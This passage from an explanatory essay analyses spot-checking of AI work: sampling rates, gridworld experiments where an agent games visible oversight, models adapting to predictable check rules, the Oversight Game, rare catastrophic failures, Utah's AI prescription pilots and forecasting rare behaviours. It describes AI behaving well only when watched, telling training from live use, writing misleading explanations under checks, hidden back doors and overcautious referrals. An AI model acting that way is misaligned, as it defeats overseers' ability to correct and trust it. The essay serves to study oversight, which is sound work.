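Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. At a 2% checking rate, the most heavily penalised answer had an advantage of −28.7, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined answers dominated each training step. The judges whom Becker cited were also right about this model, though a taste for risk isn't needed to explain its behaviour. More frequent checks also made the rewards more accurate, although a version with accurate rewards and no fines gained only 1.4 points over no checks. Each row comes from three training runs with a small model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

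### The gridworld experiments

The deterrence condition assumes that the policy cannot distinguish answers that will be checked from those that won't. *Gradient Routing* (2024) includes an early experiment in which it could. A small neural network controlled an agent on a five-by-five grid. One square held a diamond, which the agent was supposed to reach, and another held a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. An episode ended when the agent reached either square or after 32 moves.

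At the start of each episode, each of the two squares had probability p of being put under oversight, and the agent could see which squares were. In the simplest form of training, the agent earned a point for reaching the diamond or for reaching a ghost that was not under oversight, and lost a point for reaching a ghost that was.

The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts otherwise. More oversight during training improved its average score, but largely because more of the test grids also had oversight. Its behaviour on grids without oversight was still poor.

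Hiding the oversight from the agent would have changed its incentives. Reaching a ghost would give it an average reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the overall oversight rate. Suppose the diamond is three moves further away and each move reduces the reward by 3%, the discount used to score the experiment. The diamond is then worth about 0.91 of a point, so the ghost is the better choice only if p is below about 4.4%. When the agent can see that a ghost is not under oversight, it faces no penalty there, whatever the value of p.

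Discarding the episodes without oversight didn't work either, however long the training lasted. But an agent trained on a random subset of episodes, with the true outcome known for each, did eventually learn the task. So the problem was partly that oversight depended on where the agent chose to go, not just that labels were scarce.

*Gradient Routing* proposes using the labels to decide which part of the network learns from an episode. Under oversight, training updated only one module when the agent reached a diamond and only another when it reached a ghost. The researchers then steered the agent with the diamond module alone. This approach beat the other methods with as little as 1% oversight, and at 5% it did about as well as they did with six times more oversight.

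Other researchers later repeated the experiment and asked how much of the simple method's failure was ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its few labelled cases too closely. The simple method's performance rose before it fell, so they set aside some of the episodes with oversight, tested the agent on those during training, and kept the version that scored best. At 1% oversight, the simple method then did almost as well as gradient routing.

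Overfitting alone would make an agent do badly on any new grid, with or without oversight. An agent that avoids ghosts only under oversight is gaming, and the researchers who repeated the experiment also came to see it that way. Their result is still useful because it shows that the agent behaved fairly well for a time before gaming came to dominate its behaviour, as in over-optimisation. But stopping at that stage requires the set-aside episodes to be representative of the rest. An agent that behaves well only under oversight could keep scoring well on them while it gets worse elsewhere.

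### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI system chooses at each step whether to act on its own or ask for a check, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the planned action with a safer one or shut the system down. Otherwise the planned action goes ahead, so the human cannot override an AI that acts on its own.

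Overman and Bayati proved that if the AI gains by acting on its own in some situation instead of asking, the human does not lose by it. This holds under two conditions:

- The game is a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single shared function rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes its behaviour.
- Being asked is a burden. Apart from what the shared function captures, the human must not become worse off when the AI asks less often.

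The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the human and the AI the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid with pools of lava, which the AI had not encountered in its original training. The human player could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal. After training, the AI asked and the human oversaw on 28% of steps, and the AI reached its goal without touching the lava. The method also reduced safety violations in simulated tasks with tools such as email and payment services, though in those tasks a language model played the human.

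Gaming breaks the theorem's conditions because a policy can earn 0.1 more from the cheap evaluator while making the code worse for the company. An approximate version of the theorem allows each player a private reward of up to κ per step and limits the human's loss to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.1, the limit is 40, not far below the penalty of 50 for touching lava in the grid experiment. The Oversight Game therefore shows how to allocate checks when the AI's incentives are nearly right, but the developer cannot rely on the AI to ask for checks when they are not.

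### When a model can tell that it is being checked

The sampling rate in the deterrence condition is the chance that an answer is checked, given everything the policy can detect. Suppose half of the company's changes are to its main product and half are to its internal tools. If it reviews 18% of the product changes and 2% of the tool changes, it reviews 10% overall, just above the 9% it needs, but the policy still gains by gaming the tool changes. The condition has to hold separately for each group of answers the policy can tell apart. In the gridworld, the rate was effectively 100% for squares under oversight and zero for the others.

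In 2026, Wang and colleagues found a first sign that language models can adapt to a predictable rule for choosing checks. One version of their experiment checked an answer whenever the cheap evaluator's score exceeded a second evaluator's by more than a fixed margin. During training, about 3.7% more answers fell just below that margin than a smooth distribution would predict, compared with 0.1% when checks were random. The difference was small enough to be chance. The model also didn't escape checks on a large scale, since the share of answers checked rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and these runs had the highest win rate of any with partial checking, at 73.1%.

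This is much weaker than recognising a test from its surroundings, because the policy only had to learn which answers tended to bring penalties, not what a check was.

If the company selects answers at random after they are written, every answer has the same chance of being sampled, whatever the policy can detect. The company then could not sample 18% of answers for one product and 2% for another.

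But random checks protect only the work they sample from. If the company samples changes only during training, a policy that can tell training from live use may behave well in training and badly in use. The verdicts would be accurate for the training work but misleading about the live work. Sampling live work at the same rate fixes this, provided the company keeps training the policy on the verdicts.

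The check itself can also reveal to the policy that it is being checked. A specialist who reads a finished code change judges work the policy wrote before the draw that selects answers for checking. But in a debate, or any check that asks the policy to explain or repeat its work, the policy writes new text after its answer has been selected. If it recognises this, it may give a careful explanation of careless work. The developer can limit this by locking the original answer before the draw and basing the verdict only on that answer, although the explanation may still influence the judge.

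## Rare and severe failures that a sample misses

A sampling rate high enough to give an accurate average, or even to deter gaming, can still be far too low to find a rare failure. Suppose one code change in 10,000 silently deletes customer records. The company's AI would write about ten such changes a month, and nine out of ten monthly samples would miss them all.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

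If a share f of answers contain the failure, each answer has a chance p × f of being a checked failure. As with comprehension audits, the chance that N answers include at least one is

1 − (1 − pf)^N

If specialists check 1% of answers and one answer in 10,000 contains a failure, then a million answers, which is ten months of work for the company's AI, will contain about 100 failures. Specialists will check one of these on average, but there is a 37% chance that they check none. To raise the chance of seeing at least one to 95%, the company could wait for three million answers and about 300 failures. Or it could check 3% of answers from the start, which would cost $3 million over the ten months instead of $1 million.

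The formula assumes that specialists recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise 60%, the chance of finding at least one falls from 63% to 45%. The formula also assumes a separate draw for each answer. If the company drew whole work sessions instead, and an AI agent made all 100 mistakes in one session, the chance of finding any of them would be 1%.

On average, 99 failures go unchecked before a specialist sees the first one. This number depends only on p, for the same reason that the M/p bound divides by p. A rarer failure takes longer to find, but it has done just as much damage by then, unless a customer notices it first. If each failure costs $500 to repair, the company loses about $50,000 before it finds the problem. If each one destroys a customer's only copy of its accounts, 99 undetected failures are far too many to accept.

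### What clean checks can rule out

Specialists may also check many answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. By this "rule of three", the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence after n clean checks. For example, after 300 clean checks it is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 checks in a row only about 5% of the time.

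If all the company's 1,000 monthly reviews were clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3%, which could still mean up to 300 failures a month. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reviews, or two and a half years at the company's current rate. A single failure among the n checks raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If specialists miss 40% of failures, the limit is 5/n even when they find none.

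The company also has to start counting reviews again after retraining, because the new version may fail in new ways. With weekly retraining and 250 reviews a week, it could never show that any version's failure rate was below 1.2%.

### Utah's prescription renewals

The same arithmetic applies to a scheme already in use. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests from Utah residents to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which both sides have signed despite its title. Physicians' reviews become less frequent in three phases:

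- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement also provides for a language model to review every patient interaction, so the last phase would combine this cheap review with a costly check on a sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the sample as random.

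If the reviews of the first 250 patients were all clean, they would put the error rate below 1.2%. Another 1,000 clean reviews would lower the limit to 0.24%, or about one renewal in 400. These limits apply to all the drugs together. Spread evenly, 1,250 patients come to six or seven per drug, and after seven clean reviews the error rate for a single drug could still be as high as 35%. (For so few checks, 3/n is too rough, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

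News reports describe somewhat different terms. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would put the upper limit on each class's failure rate at 1.2%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second phase. If that means 100 reviews instead of 1,000, the combined upper limit after both phases is 0.86%.

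The last phase would give much weaker evidence at the present volume. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month. Checking 5–10% of these would mean 13 to 26 reviews a month. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, there would be about three such errors a year, and reviewers would have a 14% to 27% chance of seeing at least one. With 100,000 renewals a year, reviewers would almost certainly find one, but on average 9 to 19 others would go unchecked first.

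So far, the reviews have found plenty of ordinary disagreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals in the first five months. A second physician often sided with the AI, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. By September, both reviewers had disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. A few hundred reviews are enough to find problems this common.

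Severe errors are harder to rule out. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by September, so even a perfect record would leave an upper limit of at least 0.5% on the rate of serious harm. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but agreement rates would not reveal a serious error in one renewal in 1,000 amid the physicians' ordinary disagreements.

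A second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, has explicit pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the system to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The second mark allows up to nine disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would meet it 46% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.5% about 7% of the time. Trivial and dangerous disagreements also count equally toward both marks.

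The consumer group Public Citizen objects, in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This objection is much stronger for rare, severe errors than for common ones. A patient with a 30-day supply may also have taken most of it before a monthly review finds the mistake.

### The low-stakes setting

Whether a missed failure matters depends on how much harm the AI can do before anyone corrects it. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

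Spot-checking suits this setting because harm accumulates slowly enough for retraining to correct the AI. When the work changes, the AI may do badly until it is retrained, but if each mistake is minor, the total harm is small. Theorists can prove a guarantee of this kind for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

He also gives a rough test of whether stakes are low, using two quantities from the debate-based safety plan: ρ, the largest loss from one decision, and k, the delay before retraining, counted here in decisions. The AI can do up to ρ × k of damage before it is retrained, and this should be small compared with everything at stake. With 10,000 changes per three-day review, ρ × k is $1 million if the worst possible change costs $100 to undo, and $10 billion if it costs $1 million. With spot-checking, k must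 also include the wait for a failure to appear in the sample.

An AI can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still do enormous damage if people didn't understand the steps. The overseer would approve each one, so checking a larger sample wouldn't help.

### When a single action does the harm

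An AI agent with the right permissions can delete a database and all its backups with one command. Checking afterwards can't bring back the data, even if every action is checked and every verdict is accurate. A check before the action could prevent the loss, but at p = 1% it would stop only one such command in a hundred. Deterrence doesn't solve this either, because a network in training learns from penalties it has already received, and the data would be lost before the first penalty.

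The worst of these actions would also prevent any later correction. Christiano counts stakes as low only if no AI can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources from people.

A formal guarantee on average harm may not prevent a single disaster. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several weak overseers score each action an agent is considering, along with a safe default such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from those of the default, the larger its penalty. A factor λ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and after each action it changes by η × (ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the developer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 1% and η at 1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.99 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so it takes 99 harmless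 actions to bring λ back to its earlier value.

This keeps the long-run average of ℓ at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rates of harm were close to their targets. But an average of 1% over a million actions allows 10,000 fully harmful ones, and the harm score cannot exceed 1, however severe the outcome. The method also has to observe the harm after every action, and a company that samples 1% of its answers would observe very little of it.

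### Whether the line belongs there

Christiano suggests that the problem of making AI safe splits roughly into handling low-stakes situations and preventing catastrophes. When stakes are low, the main task is to find a good training objective, which in spot-checking means that the overseer must judge the sampled answers correctly. Preventing catastrophes requires an AI that won't fail badly even once in a new situation.

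Some readers doubted that this was the best assumption to make. One saw it mainly as a way to set aside the problem of changing circumstances, and thought it would be about as tidy to assume that the AI is trying to pursue the right objective. Christiano replied that it is unclear what "trying" means in unfamiliar situations. His assumption is about the world the AI works in, not the AI itself, which makes it harder to cheat by assuming the solution. The reader largely accepted this.

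Another reader pointed out that with frequent retraining, the AI doesn't have to generalize far to unfamiliar work, but the training signal still has to be accurate on that work. If the company's AI starts writing a kind of code that no specialist has reviewed before, the specialists have to judge it correctly from the start. This objection is harder to answer, because random sampling doesn't improve the specialists' judgement.

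The same reader wondered whether the assumption favours training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano holds that the stakes have to be low in the original problem, and that a method that introduces high stakes has failed to solve it.

A personal research note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, treats high stakes as a separate problem rather than a harder version of the same one. The high-stakes problem requires only that no single action does something terrible, so slow damage from many small steps doesn't count. A system could therefore pass either test and fail the other. The company would need both spot checks on ordinary code and separate controls on commands it can't undo.

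### Systematic and isolated failures

Small samples are good at finding systematic failures, which recur whenever certain conditions arise. Suppose the AI misuses a date library in every change that involves it, and 2% of changes do. Then 150 random reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of those changes. Once a reviewer catches the misuse, the cheap evaluator can learn the pattern, and training can remove it from the other 2,000 or so affected changes a month.

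An isolated failure has no such pattern. If an unusual combination of circumstances produces one disastrous change among 100,000, there is a 99% chance that no specialist reviews it. Finding it would prevent the disaster if the verdict arrived in time, but the evaluator would learn little about the next one.

Some failures are systematic but have a rare trigger. If an AI always mishandles 29 February, several months of samples may still contain no example. The same is true of an AI that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. More random checks of ordinary work help very little with such failures. The developer has to look where they are likely to occur, or create the conditions that trigger them.

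### Checking high-risk categories in full

The most direct remedy is to review every answer in the categories where a mistake could be severe, before anyone acts on it. Suppose 0.5% of the company's changes can delete data or move money. Reviewing all 500 a month costs $50,000, half the budget. The sampling rate for everything else falls to about 0.5%, so an average of about 200 failures there go unchecked before the first is discovered, twice as many as before. That is a good trade if the severe failures are in the chosen categories.

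Utah's pilots also use this remedy. Doctronic's AI may not renew controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician. Legion's AI must do the same at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI passed 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious, so nearly 9% of all requests went to physicians unnecessarily. The rule also missed cases. The first reviewer wanted more information on 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended.

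A rule for escalating cases can only use information the AI has. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic found nothing in the public documents to show that Doctronic's system has access to patients' lab results or physicians' notes. Without that access, a patient whose latest blood test shows a problem could be treated as routine.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers can also try to cause a rare failure instead of waiting for one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from Anthropic, mentions optimising for the behaviour during testing as a natural way to find it. The company might have another model write requests designed to make its AI delete records. If this raised the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, then 300 reviews would have a 95% chance of finding a case and would cost $30,000. Random reviews of ordinary work would cost $3 million for the same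 chance.

Deliberately searching for failures saves effort, but it doesn't show how common they are. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although nobody had reported a serious incident. The state's AI office judged that safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. Both findings can be true, since typical users don't behave like attackers. If a search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the cases were not a random sample of real work. The AI may still fail in a way the searchers didn't think of.

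### Extrapolating to rare failures

A third option is to estimate the rate of severe failures from milder ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 reviewed changes, 100 score below five out of ten, 10 score below four, and one scores below three. Each step down is ten times rarer, so about one change in 10,000 should score below two, or ten a month. The company would get this estimate from reviews it has already paid for, though the last step of the pattern is based on a single change.

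*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies a more careful version of this idea to the queries a model receives. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the more queries a model receives, the more likely it is that one of them has a high probability. The researchers fit an extreme-value distribution, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, and extend the trend to the number of queries expected in real use.

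As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries produces the behaviour once in ten million attempts, the riskiest of 1,000 once in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in 100,000. If this trend continues, the riskiest of ten million queries will produce it once in 100 attempts. Ordinary tests on 10,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour even once.

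An ordinary spot check shows only whether one answer failed. To measure elicitation probabilities, the developer has to calculate them from the model's output probabilities or run each query many times. Running 1,000 queries 10,000 times each produces ten million answers. The developer could afford to judge that many only with a cheap evaluator, and the forecast would then miss the kinds of failure that evaluator misses.

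The forecasts also depend on the test queries resembling future ones. The Anthropic researchers hope that past use will be representative for many kinds of risk, and they suggest updating the forecasts as new evidence arrives during deployment. They note that searching for failures and forecasting them rely on different assumptions, which is a good reason to use both.

For the company's review scores, the assumption is that disastrous code changes are extreme versions of mediocre ones. This is plausible for careless mistakes. But otherwise excellent code can contain a hidden back door, and we can't estimate how often that happens from the scores of sloppy changes.
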